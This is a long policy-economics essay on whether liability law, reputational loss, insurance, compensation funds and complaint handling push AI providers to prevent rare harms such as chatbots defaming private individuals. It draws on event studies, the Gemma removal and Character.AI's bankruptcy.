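The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. If several firms are liable, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them.

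The Directive entitles individuals to compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and loss of data, except data used even partly for work. It does not cover harm to reputation, and its preamble states that purely economic losses do not create liability by themselves, so a musician could not use it to recover the fee for a cancelled concert. Someone who became clinically depressed after a false accusation might have a claim, if a court accepted that one false sentence can make software defective.

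European families of users who die may therefore find it easier to claim compensation, but people in Holmen's position still depend on national defamation law and the data protection rules cited in his complaint. The EU's AI Act adds little for them. The Munich court noted that the Act's relevant provisions allow complaints to a market surveillance authority but do not affect claims under national law.

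American laws on the most advanced AI systems target disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Neither law gives an injured person a right to sue.

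In the invented example, 100 people a year lose a total of $20 million. After 50 years the losses would reach $1 billion, but they would still fall outside California's definition because each person's loss comes from a separate incident.

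## When bad publicity disciplines a firm

A provider that expects to pay little in court may still lose business when an error becomes public. Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* reports that 38 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 now cite reputational risk from AI, more than cite any other AI risk. Bad publicity can make up for weak liability only if it costs a firm enough even when the person harmed is a stranger.

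### Measuring lost reputation

Reputational loss is the value a firm loses, beyond fines, damages and repair costs, because people trade with it on worse terms. Customers may leave or expect a discount, and lenders may charge more interest. Economists estimate the loss with an event study, which compares the firm's share price around the day of bad news with the price they would have expected without it.

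They first estimate how the share usually moves with the stock market, often from about a year of earlier prices. The abnormal return on a given day is then

abnormal return = R − (α + β·M),

where R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and α and β describe the usual relationship between them. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion falls 3 percent on a day when the market's movement predicted a fall of 1 percent. The abnormal loss is 2 percent, or $200 million. If investors expect fines, damages and repairs to cost $60 million, the other $140 million is the reputational loss.

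The $60 million is usually the hardest number to find, because news of an American investigation can come out over several years while investors guess at the penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided most of the guessing by studying Britain between 2001 and January 2011. Financial regulators there normally announced a case only when it was over, and published the fine and any compensation at the same time. Private lawsuits seldom followed. The three economists started with 341 announcements and dropped those about individuals and unlisted firms, as well as cases where the news had leaked or other events might have moved the price. That left 40, with these average results over three days, as shares of each firm's value:

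| Whom the firm harmed | Cases | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | None (a gain of 0.43%) |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. But all of it came from firms that had harmed people who traded with them, for instance by mis-selling financial products. The other firms had manipulated share prices, broken reporting rules or failed to guard against money laundering. They had a small reputational gain that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

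A bank's customers have a reason to leave if it mis-sells a pension to one of them, but lax controls on money laundering do not threaten an ordinary depositor. Armour and colleagues tested whether firms instead lost value because they had to give up a profitable abuse. Among the customer and investor cases, they found no larger losses where the misconduct had clearly been profitable.

Evidence from a much larger set of pollution cases supports the same conclusion as these fourteen. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost them. The following details come from a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty figures for 148 of them. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 percent when an allegation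 was first reported. Excluding cases that became public only at settlement, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but that fifth could have been due to chance. In earlier work on fraud, where the victims do trade with the firm, they had attributed over 90 percent of the penalty to lost reputation.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data added and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. It also found that legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the firms paying them. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

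*Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU column about the British study, concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, because reputational damage does not add to the fine in these cases.

### Is a defamed person a third party?

A person defamed by a chatbot is usually a third party in this sense, because somebody else typed the question and read the answer. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Many of those incidents involved deliberate misuse, so the finding does not measure how often errors harm third parties. If bad publicity about AI errors affects firms as bad publicity about pollution does, it should cost the provider very little.

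The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a false accusation can harm the customer as well as the person accused, whereas a factory's pollution doesn't make its steel any weaker. The Sipekne'katik First Nation relied on Google's overview and lost its headliner, and an employer who believes a chatbot's invention may reject a good applicant. Customers therefore have a selfish reason to care about false statements if they hear about them and conclude that the system is less reliable than they had thought. But many users already know that chatbots make things up, so one more example may not change their minds.

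Users might also fear becoming the next victim. This fear disciplines a firm well when the firm harms its own customers. Someone who reads that a bank wrongly froze an account can move to another bank. But cancelling a subscription doesn't protect someone who fears what ChatGPT might write about them, just as giving up Google would not have helped MacIsaac. They might still cancel in protest or support a stricter law.

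Share prices are also too crude to measure the losses that matter here. In the earlier invented example, a $5 million fix would spare 80 of the 100 people harmed each year but save the firm only $560,000. If one of the 100 harms became a public scandal and cost the firm $5.55 million in lost business, the fix would just pay for itself. For a firm worth $100 billion, that loss is less than 0.006 percent of its value, too small for an event study to detect among the ordinary daily movements of the share price. The pollution studies therefore show that reputational losses are small compared with the value of a whole company, but they cannot show that these losses are small compared with the price of a filter.

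An event study also measures only how investors react to news they didn't expect. If they already expect a company's chatbot to defame someone now and then, the share price will hardly move when it does. Brady (2018), in *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, suggested that American investors had become less surprised by pollution over the years, which would explain why later violations moved prices less.

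### What share prices show about AI failures

No published event study seems to have isolated false statements about individuals, but several have examined AI failures more broadly. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that firm value fell afterwards, more so in recent years than in earlier ones. Accuracy failures reduced firm value most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

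That order partly fits the pattern in the British cases. An inaccurate service disappoints the people who pay for it, while an unfair one often hurts people who don't, such as job applicants. Privacy fits less well because it ranks third even though a leak typically exposes a firm's own customers. The researchers sorted failures by type, which is only a rough guide to who was hurt. A fall in firm value can also reflect expected fines and lawsuits as well as damage to the firm's reputation.

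They found that small firms lost proportionally more than large ones, as Armour and colleagues had found in Britain. Large companies run many of the systems that write about people, so these providers would probably lose proportionally less than the average listed company.

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines what investors expected before anything had gone wrong. It compares American companies' stock returns around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, grouped by environmental, social and governance ratings. Over about two weeks, companies in the bottom fifth of the ratings lost 2.9 percent relative to market-based predictions, while the top fifth gained about 1 percent. The link between ratings and returns was stronger for companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social ratings, especially those for data privacy and security.

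Investors thus appear to believe that careless use of AI will cost companies money. But Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology firms to study businesses that adopt AI. A retailer that leaks its customers' data has harmed people it depends on, so its case is weak evidence about a search engine that defames a fiddler.

Companies' warnings to investors are another kind of evidence. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. The share was 41 percent when the incident harmed individuals or organisations and 78 percent when it harmed society at large. Companies seem to take more notice of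 harm when an identifiable victim might complain or sue, which is some comfort to people in MacIsaac's position.

This is limited comfort, because a vague warning about AI often counted as disclosure, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. The researchers suggest that a single error may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. They observed disclosures, not costs, so they could not tell whether an undisclosed incident had cost the company anything. Their sample also leaves out firms they class as privately held, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. These firms can lose customers too, but an event study cannot detect the loss because they have no public share price.

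### Rivals who share the blame or gain the customers

A scandal at one provider can also hurt or help its rivals by changing how people see them. The direction of this reputational spillover affects how much each firm will spend on preventing errors.

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China with lead paint. The economists Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that American shoppers then bought fewer toys of similar kinds, even from manufacturers that had recalled nothing. According to research by Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, other German carmakers also lost sales in the United States after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, apparently because buyers treated German engineering as having a single reputation.

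In Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of group reputation, outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by the group. Each member therefore gets only part of the credit or blame for its own conduct. Once a group has a bad name, its members have even less reason to behave well because outsiders will distrust them anyway, so the bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it.

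Suppose five equally large providers share one reputation. If they split the $5.55 million cost of the scandal in the example equally, the firm responsible loses only $1.11 million. The $5 million fix would then save the firm only about $1.4 million, so it would no longer make the fix.

AI providers may encourage this sharing of blame when they describe false answers as a property of the technology. At a Senate hearing in autumn 2025, a Google representative called such fabrications "a known issue", according to an extract published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Someone who accepts that all language models make things up has little reason to switch from Google to a competitor.

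If customers can tell providers apart, a scandal may instead send them to a rival. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example of how one firm's bad news can lift another's shares. If AMD's rise also pulls up the industry index that an economist compares Intel against, Intel's loss will look larger than it was.

The prospect of losing customers to a rival gives a firm a strong incentive to prevent errors. This incentive can even be too strong, because the rival's gain offsets part of the firm's loss, so society loses less than the firm does. For false statements about strangers, though, the more likely problem seems to be that firms share the blame, because nobody publishes figures that would show customers which chatbot defames people least often.

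Evidence of spillover from AI failures is thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) examines AI incidents at five American financial firms. The firms' shares fell by an average of 21 percent, and the financial industry's by 0.13 percent over three days. With only five firms, one disaster could account for most of the average, and the industry's fall is so small that it needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

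Spillovers also occur within a company. A scandal over a minor product may hurt a much more profitable one with the same owner, so a large provider has a reason to act even when the minor product earns almost nothing. This may help explain how Google treated its Gemma model.

### A senator's complaint

Gemma is a family of small Google language models that developers can download and build into their products. People could also try it on AI Studio, a Google website for testing models. In late October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against her. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, the model had produced made-up allegations and links to fake news articles.

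She published the letter on a Friday, and within hours Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google was vague about its reasons, but the timing suggests that the letter was one of them. The company said it had never meant Gemma for consumers' factual questions, and developers could still use the model (Android Authority, 2025, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*).

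The removal stopped Gemma from answering anyone's questions on that website, so it was broader than a case-by-case fix. It did not fix the root cause, because the model itself stayed the same. In a second letter (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, 2025), Blackburn complained that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that developers had already built it into hundreds of products. By her account, Google replied that such fabrications were unavoidable in all language models.

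She pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not repeat the accusation when asked the same question, and argued that Google therefore knew how to prevent it. One question to one model is weak evidence of that. Gemini may have done better because it is larger, and a developer cannot necessarily give a small model the same knowledge. But the developer could still train a small model to decline questions about crimes by named people, which would make a product meant for programmers only slightly less useful.

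The evidence is against Blackburn's other complaint, that Gemma was politically biased. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reported that Gemma gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question about several Democratic senators. The model seems to have followed a formula whenever it lacked facts. If so, it could have made up similar accusations against many people, most of whom could not have got a reply from Google's chief executive.

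### Whose case gets attention

Google responded quickly to Blackburn, whereas Robby Starbuck alleges that its false statements about him continued for almost two years after his first warning. The false claim about Blackburn seems to have harmed her much less than the lost concert harmed MacIsaac, yet it brought the quickest response of the three.

Blackburn's prominence might explain the difference, but there are other explanations. Removing one model from a free testing tool costs little, whereas removing AI Overviews from searches for people's names would affect Google's main business. Blackburn also had power over the company beyond bad publicity, because senators write laws and question executives in public. Starbuck is well known too, but his fame did not get him a quick correction from Google. The case is therefore better evidence that political power speeds up a cheap fix than that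 publicity leads to an expensive one.

Public embarrassment does sometimes lead firms to withdraw a product. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of reported failures of language model applications, found damage to the deploying firm's reputation in almost 90 percent of cases. In about a fifth of those, the consequences were severe, and the firm often took the system offline. The high share is unsurprising because the review could include only failures that had become public. Its severe cases include a parcel company's chatbot and a car dealership's, which became famous more for being funny than for doing serious harm. Journalists choose stories that readers will enjoy or recognise, so they may pass over a private person's lost job. Publicity has had similar effects outside AI, where social media companies have restored accounts after journalists called and search engines have changed their results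 after press investigations.

A provider can often respond to a senator's complaint by protecting only prominent people, instead of making a root-cause fix that would protect everyone. This makes unequal attention matter more. Suppose that only famous people's cases become scandals, and that the firm in the example could check its answers about 10,000 famous people for $100 each a year. For $1 million, it would avoid the $5.55 million scandal and come out about $4.5 million ahead, while the root-cause fix would only break even. The firm would choose the checks, and 99 of the 100 people harmed each year would be no better off.

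Famous people are also easier to protect because there is more reliable text about them. A provider could correct most false answers about senators by letting the system consult an encyclopedia, but this would not help a private citizen such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

Publicity about a system's error rate avoids this problem because it does not depend on who the victims are. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an audit that publicly named companies whose AI systems made more errors for some groups than for others. The companies then narrowed the gaps. An auditor could test for false accusations in a similar way, by asking each chatbot about thousands of little-known volunteers and publishing each provider's results. Customers could then compare providers, although the test would still miss the rarest errors.

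## Insurance for harm done by AI

Insurers compare companies' records when they set premiums, so they could in principle press AI providers to prevent rare harms even where customers and journalists do not. Liability insurance pays damages, and usually legal costs, when somebody sues the policyholder. An insured provider pays a premium instead of most of its legal losses, so its incentive to prevent errors depends on how the insurer sets that premium and what conditions the policy includes.

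### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else pays for the losses. In the invented example, a provider's system seriously harms 100 people a year. Each harm costs the provider $6,000 in expected liability (a 2 percent chance of paying $300,000) and $1,000 in lost business and handling. If an insurer covers the liability for a fixed premium, each harm costs the provider only the $1,000. The $5 million fix that would spare 80 of these people a year then saves the provider $80,000 a year instead of $560,000.

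Insurers can limit moral hazard in several ways. A deductible leaves the first part of each claim with the policyholder. Under experience rating, a firm with more past claims pays a higher premium. An insurer can also inspect a firm, refuse to cover it until it adopts a safeguard, or reject its claim if it broke the policy's terms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers that cover hacking often require customers to protect logins with a second form of identification. He also cites a study of American drivers that found safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring in return for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer still.

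For the provider in the example, these arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Provider's cost per harm | Yearly saving from the $5 million fix |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $7,000 | $560,000 |
| Full cover, fixed premium | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| $100,000 deductible, fixed premium | $3,000 | $240,000 |
| Full cover, premium equal to expected claims | $7,000 | $560,000 |

Accurate pricing can at most restore the incentive that existed without insurance. An insurer that knew exactly how risky the system was would charge $600,000 a year if the system caused 100 harms a year, and $120,000 once the fix had cut them to 20. The $480,000 discount is less than a tenth of what the fix costs. The insurer has little reason to demand the fix, and if it did, the provider could switch to an insurer that didn't. The people harmed lose $20 million a year, but the insurer bases its premium only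 on the two claims it expects to pay.

### Learning from two claims a year

In practice the discount would probably be smaller, because insurers cannot observe the risk directly. They commonly blend a firm's own record with the average for similar firms:

premium = z·(own past claims) + (1 − z)·(average claims of similar firms),

plus overheads and profit. The weight z lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of data. If z is 0.3, a fix that cuts the provider's claims by $480,000 a year will eventually lower its premium by $144,000.

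The weight is low when claims are few. In a given year, the provider in the example has about a 14 percent chance of no paid claims if it doesn't make the fix, and a 33 percent chance of at least one if it does. Five years of records would usually show the difference, with about ten claims without the fix and two with it. But a smaller provider that harms ten people a year would have one paid claim every five years, so its insurer could hardly tell from the record whether it was careful.

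### One flaw and thousands of claims

Harms that occur independently of one another are easy to insure. An insurer that covers 100 providers like the one in the example can expect about 200 claims a year, costing $60 million, and the actual total will typically differ from that by only about $4 million. The insurer can charge a little over $60 million and be fairly confident of covering its costs.

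Now suppose that all 100 providers use the same model, and that each year a flaw in it has a 1 in 50 chance of causing $3 billion of claims at once. The average is still $60 million a year, but the losses are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. The insurer would collect premiums for decades and then face a bill 50 times its annual income. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, lists the potential for large-scale harm among the reasons insurers give for retreating from AI risks. One company can also incur a very large bill if its conduct affects many people. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, Anthropic reportedly settled a copyright suit over its training data for $1.5 billion.

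Large potential losses also make insurers work harder at prevention. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The company that insures American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants regularly. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution at best reduced harm weakly and sometimes increased it.

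A false accusation that costs one person $200,000 is a routine claim for an insurer, even though it may be catastrophic for that person. But one crude rule for matching records to people can produce thousands of false matches, and thousands of claims at once, as in TransUnion's case. An insurer therefore has more reason to inspect record-matching software than to worry about individual false statements by a chatbot.

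### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, many ordinary policies covered errors by AI simply because they did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they have begun to remove it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for claims arising out of generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from a commercial general liability policy, the basic liability policy for businesses.
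- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that insures a firm's products and completed work.

ISO's standard policy defines "personal and advertising injury" to include publishing material that slanders or libels a person, so CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove cover for defamation by a chatbot. They probably matter less to Google than to ordinary businesses, because the standard policy already excludes most of this cover for companies that provide internet search or online content. A property management firm, for example, might no longer be covered if its chatbot falsely called a tenant a thief.

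Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the new forms. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin said a growing number of insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might instead cover AI for an extra premium.

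Other insurers have written their own exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, applies to almost any use of AI, and to a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Policyholder Pulse, a blog that takes the side of businesses buying insurance, argues that courts may refuse to enforce an exclusion so broad that it leaves little cover. It also points out that if any claim in a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. As of July, McMullin knew of no leading case on how to interpret the AI exclusions.

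Excluding AI harms from insurance can encourage firms to take more care. A firm that loses full cover at a fixed premium has to pay its own claims, which in the example raises its cost per harm from $1,000 to $7,000. It might then choose a safer model or make the model's provider promise to reimburse it. But the person harmed may be worse off if the firm is too small to pay.

### Who sells cover for AI

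Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but Fenwick describes these products as early-stage and not widely adopted. Specialist firms include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, and Testudo, which Carrier Management describes as an AI underwriter that tracks American lawsuits over generative AI.

A policy labelled "AI cover" may not pay for defamation. Some insurers add AI to a technology firm's existing policy but list the kinds of claim they will pay, which can leave the firm with less protection than a policy that never mentioned AI. Insurers may also ask more questions before offering cover, charge more, or set a higher deductible. None of this would help someone in MacIsaac's position unless the insurer also asked how the system checks serious claims about named people.

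The largest providers may not need outside insurers. Trout predicts that if the law merely required some form of insurance, companies such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Large corporations commonly own captives, and Fenwick reports growing interest in using them for AI risks. A captive creates little moral hazard, because the parent still pays for its own losses, but it provides no independent inspection.

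### Insurers as private regulators

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall when something already discourages firms from taking care and insurers are well placed to correct it. One example is research that benefits a whole industry. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, work that individual drivers could not have organised.

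The same approach might pay for a fix that no single provider would buy. If most of the $5 million in the example went on research that any provider could use, an insurer covering 11 similar providers would save $5.28 million a year in claims, slightly more than the fix would cost. But a competing insurer that hadn't paid for the research could then offer these safer providers lower premiums. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. However, there may not be 11 providers of that size, and the savings wouldn't cover the cost if each needed its own fix.

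The more serious objection is that a liability insurer profits when it pays fewer claims, whether or not fewer people are hurt. Trout cites research in which insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding discrimination suits rather than on treating workers better. Other researchers found that lawyers for companies insured against hacking buried damaging information. An insurer of AI providers might likewise recommend a larger disclaimer or an arbitration clause, since either would cost less than checking identities. If courts judge carelessness by industry practice, an insurer that dominates the market may even prefer that practice to stay lax.

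Trout expects the most from insurance against catastrophes that hurt third parties, because customers put little pressure on firms to prevent them. Customers also put little pressure on firms to prevent a chatbot from defaming a stranger. But Trout leaves small, infrequent accidents out of his analysis as "of least concern", and a loss of $200,000 is small by his standards. His argument for insurers as regulators therefore only weakly supports relying on them to prevent rare harms concentrated on individuals.

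In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) worry that an AI service may give most people good legal advice, which hides the few users whom a mistake ruins. Under their proposal, those users would claim directly from the provider's insurer without proving fault in court. For instance, if bad advice caused a court to dismiss a user's $5,000 claim, the insurer might pay the user in full and the provider would owe a $1,000 deductible. The insurer would also monitor error rates and adjust the premium. It would begin with mistakes that are easy to verify, such as missed filing deadlines.

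Direct claims would raise the chance that a harm leads to a payment, which experience rating cannot do. In the example, 40 of the 100 affected people discover the error. If they are users of a legal service, they know who gave them the advice, so all 40 could claim. If the insurer paid each of them $200,000 and set an accurate premium, each harm would cost the provider $81,000 on average, including handling. The $5 million fix would then save about $6.5 million a year, so the provider would make it. Direct claims would help strangers less, because only 20 of them could trace the error to the provider. With 20 payments a year, the fix would save about $3.3 million, which is less than it costs.

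Nobody has yet shown that such a scheme works. If 40 people received payment, expected claims would rise from $600,000 to $8 million a year, so the provider would need a reason to buy the policy. Ten million users might each pay an extra 80 cents a year to be covered themselves, but covering people who don't use the service would attract no customers. Monitoring would also be harder than Amir and colleagues suggest. They propose setting an acceptable error rate for each type of legal task and having insurers check it partly by random sampling, but a sample would almost never include an error that occurs once in ten million answers.

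### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what it owes the people it harms. Suppose a start-up has $2 million, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in its product will harm 100 people, who would each win $200,000 in damages. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the start-up can't lose more than $2 million, so its expected loss is only $20,000. It will refuse a $50,000 fix that would remove the risk.

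Trout concludes from company finances in mid-2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay even a $20 billion liability, while many AI start-ups could not. Claims over rare concentrated harms are far smaller, so they are more likely to go unpaid when the defendant is a small provider or a small business using someone else's model. Amir and colleagues make this point about AI legal services, which start-ups with little money can offer to thousands of people at low cost.

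In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle several suits brought by the families of young users. On 12 October, it filed for bankruptcy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. Running costs alone might have done so, since the company spent about $7 million a month on computing power from January to August and its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

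An American bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it was seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. If the court agrees, people with claims over past harm generally won't be able to sue the buyer. They will have to rely on the sale proceeds, any insurance the company has, or another defendant, such as Google in the Florida case.

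Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The winning bidder for its chatbot platform offered more than $32 million, and $24.7 million of that was cash, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million, mainly to license some of the technology. A court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

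It is still unclear how much injured claimants will receive, and the October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address their lawsuits. Suppose claimants are owed $50 million, other creditors are owed another $50 million, and all rank equally. If the two bids bring in $45 million and the bankruptcy costs $5 million, everyone gets 40 cents on the dollar. Claimants would get less if some lenders had a right to be paid first.

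### Compulsory insurance

The law could require AI firms to carry liability insurance, as several places already do for lawyers. This would help most with judgment-proof firms. An insurer that understood the start-up's risk would charge it about $200,000 a year, so the $50,000 fix would pay for itself by lowering the premium. The 100 people harmed by a flaw could also collect compensation. Trout finds strong evidence that firms cause more environmental damage when they can use bankruptcy to avoid paying for it, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. But a high premium, or an insurer's refusal to cover the firm, could keep a useful new service off the market.

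Compulsory insurance would change very little for a rich provider. Google can already pay every claim it loses, and a law that made it buy a policy would not cause more affected people to claim. Trout's preferred law would not reach rare harms to individuals, because it covers only specified catastrophes. It would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for these, without using captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure). He also considers a broader requirement that would include small accidents, but expects it to achieve little because insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and study the risk only after claims arrived.

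A milder rule would make firms disclose whether they have insurance, as more than half of American states require of lawyers. Customers of an AI legal service could then avoid uninsured providers, but a tenant rejected by AI screening software would not have that choice, because the landlord chooses the software.

### No-fault compensation funds

A compensation fund could pay affected people without making them sue or prove that anyone was careless. It could also pay people who know that an AI system harmed them but cannot identify the provider. In the example, all 40 people who discover the error could receive $200,000 each, for a total of $8 million a year.

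The effect on prevention depends on who pays for the fund. The United States finances its oil spill fund largely through a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout expects such funds to create the worst moral hazard, because a careful company pays the same tax as a careless one. He thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. A fixed charge on each AI answer would have the same weakness. If lawmakers also abolished the right to sue, the $5 million fix would save the provider only the $80,000 in lost business and handling.

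The fund could instead bill the provider for every harm it can trace. With 20 such bills a year, the fix would save the provider about $3.3 million, almost six times as much as under the present system. The provider would still not make a $5 million fix, but it would make many cheaper ones that it now skips.

A fund that paid $200,000 for a false sentence would also tempt people to coax a chatbot into defaming them. To prevent this, the fund would have to require evidence that someone else had read the sentence and acted on it. MacIsaac could have submitted the chief's letter, but a job applicant who never heard back from an employer would have no such evidence.

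## The economics of handling complaints

Most people with a grievance complain to the firm long before they think of suing. A complaint gives the firm information about a defect. It also costs money, because somebody has to read and check it, and the firm may have to offer a remedy.

CFI Group, a consultancy founded by the marketing professor Claes Fornell, calls complaints early warnings that arrive sooner than market research and cost less than losing customers. It concedes that a firm can seldom tell from complaints whether many other customers have the same problem. A firm that reads complaints to find common problems will probably treat a rare harm concentrated on a few individuals as an oddity.

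Information is also no use to a firm that would not act on it. In the earlier invented example, a $5 million fix saves the AI provider only $560,000 a year, so the provider would not make the fix even if a complaint revealed the exact cause of the errors. Reading complaints may even increase a provider's legal risk. American public figures suing for defamation have to prove actual malice, so a provider that reads a warning from one and does nothing may be worse off than one that never read it, unless a court treats the failure to look as reckless.

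### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers let down by a firm can stop buying, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses revenue but doesn't learn what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but complaining takes effort and the firm can ignore it. Hirschman thought voice mattered most where leaving was difficult. Beard, Macher and Mayo found in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* that theory alone could not settle how competition affects the number of complaints, but their data on local telephone service supported Hirschman's view.

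*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models an unspoken bargain in which the customer complains instead of leaving, and the firm responds because it wants to keep the customer. The bargain works better in a concentrated market, even though customers there find it harder to leave, because each customer brings in more profit. The paper tests this on tweets about US airlines. People tweeted more when flights ran later than usual, and the increase was larger in cities where the airline was dominant. Airlines were also more likely to answer their more valuable customers. Replying to a tweet falls well short of fixing the problem, but the pattern suggests that firms give more attention to complainants who are worth more to them.

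Someone who isn't a customer, such as Ashley MacIsaac, has no business to withdraw and so has nothing to offer in such a bargain. People in his position depend more on complaining than customers do, but they have less leverage unless a court, a regulator or a newspaper takes an interest.

### Generosity that keeps customers

In 1987 Fornell and the economist Birger Wernerfelt made a case for treating complainants generously. Some dissatisfied customers leave without a word, and the firm then has to pay for advertising to replace them. If they complain instead, the firm has a chance to keep them. Suppose a customer will bring in $200 of future profit, and that 60 percent of customers leave if the firm rejects their complaint but only 10 percent leave if it offers a remedy. The remedy is worth

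(0.6 − 0.1) × $200 = $100

to the firm, which should be willing to pay up to that much even over a product that earned it $15. Fornell and Wernerfelt concluded that firms should often encourage dissatisfied customers to complain. Fornell and Wernerfelt (1988), in *A Model for Customer Complaint Management*, then worked out the best level of compensation for a monopolist and for competing firms, and derived a formula for the market share that a firm can gain by managing complaints.

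The argument holds only if the complainant's future business depends on how the firm handles the complaint. If Google will earn the same profit from MacIsaac whatever it does about his complaint, the sum above is zero. The argument also fails when a firm has closed a customer's account for fraud. The firm believes the customer is costing it money, so it sees no profit in winning them back, even if the accusation is false.

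### Layers of staff

*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) explains how a firm can profit by making complaints tiresome. The first employee a customer reaches is authorized to pay only a little, and anyone who wants more needs more time and patience to reach a manager.

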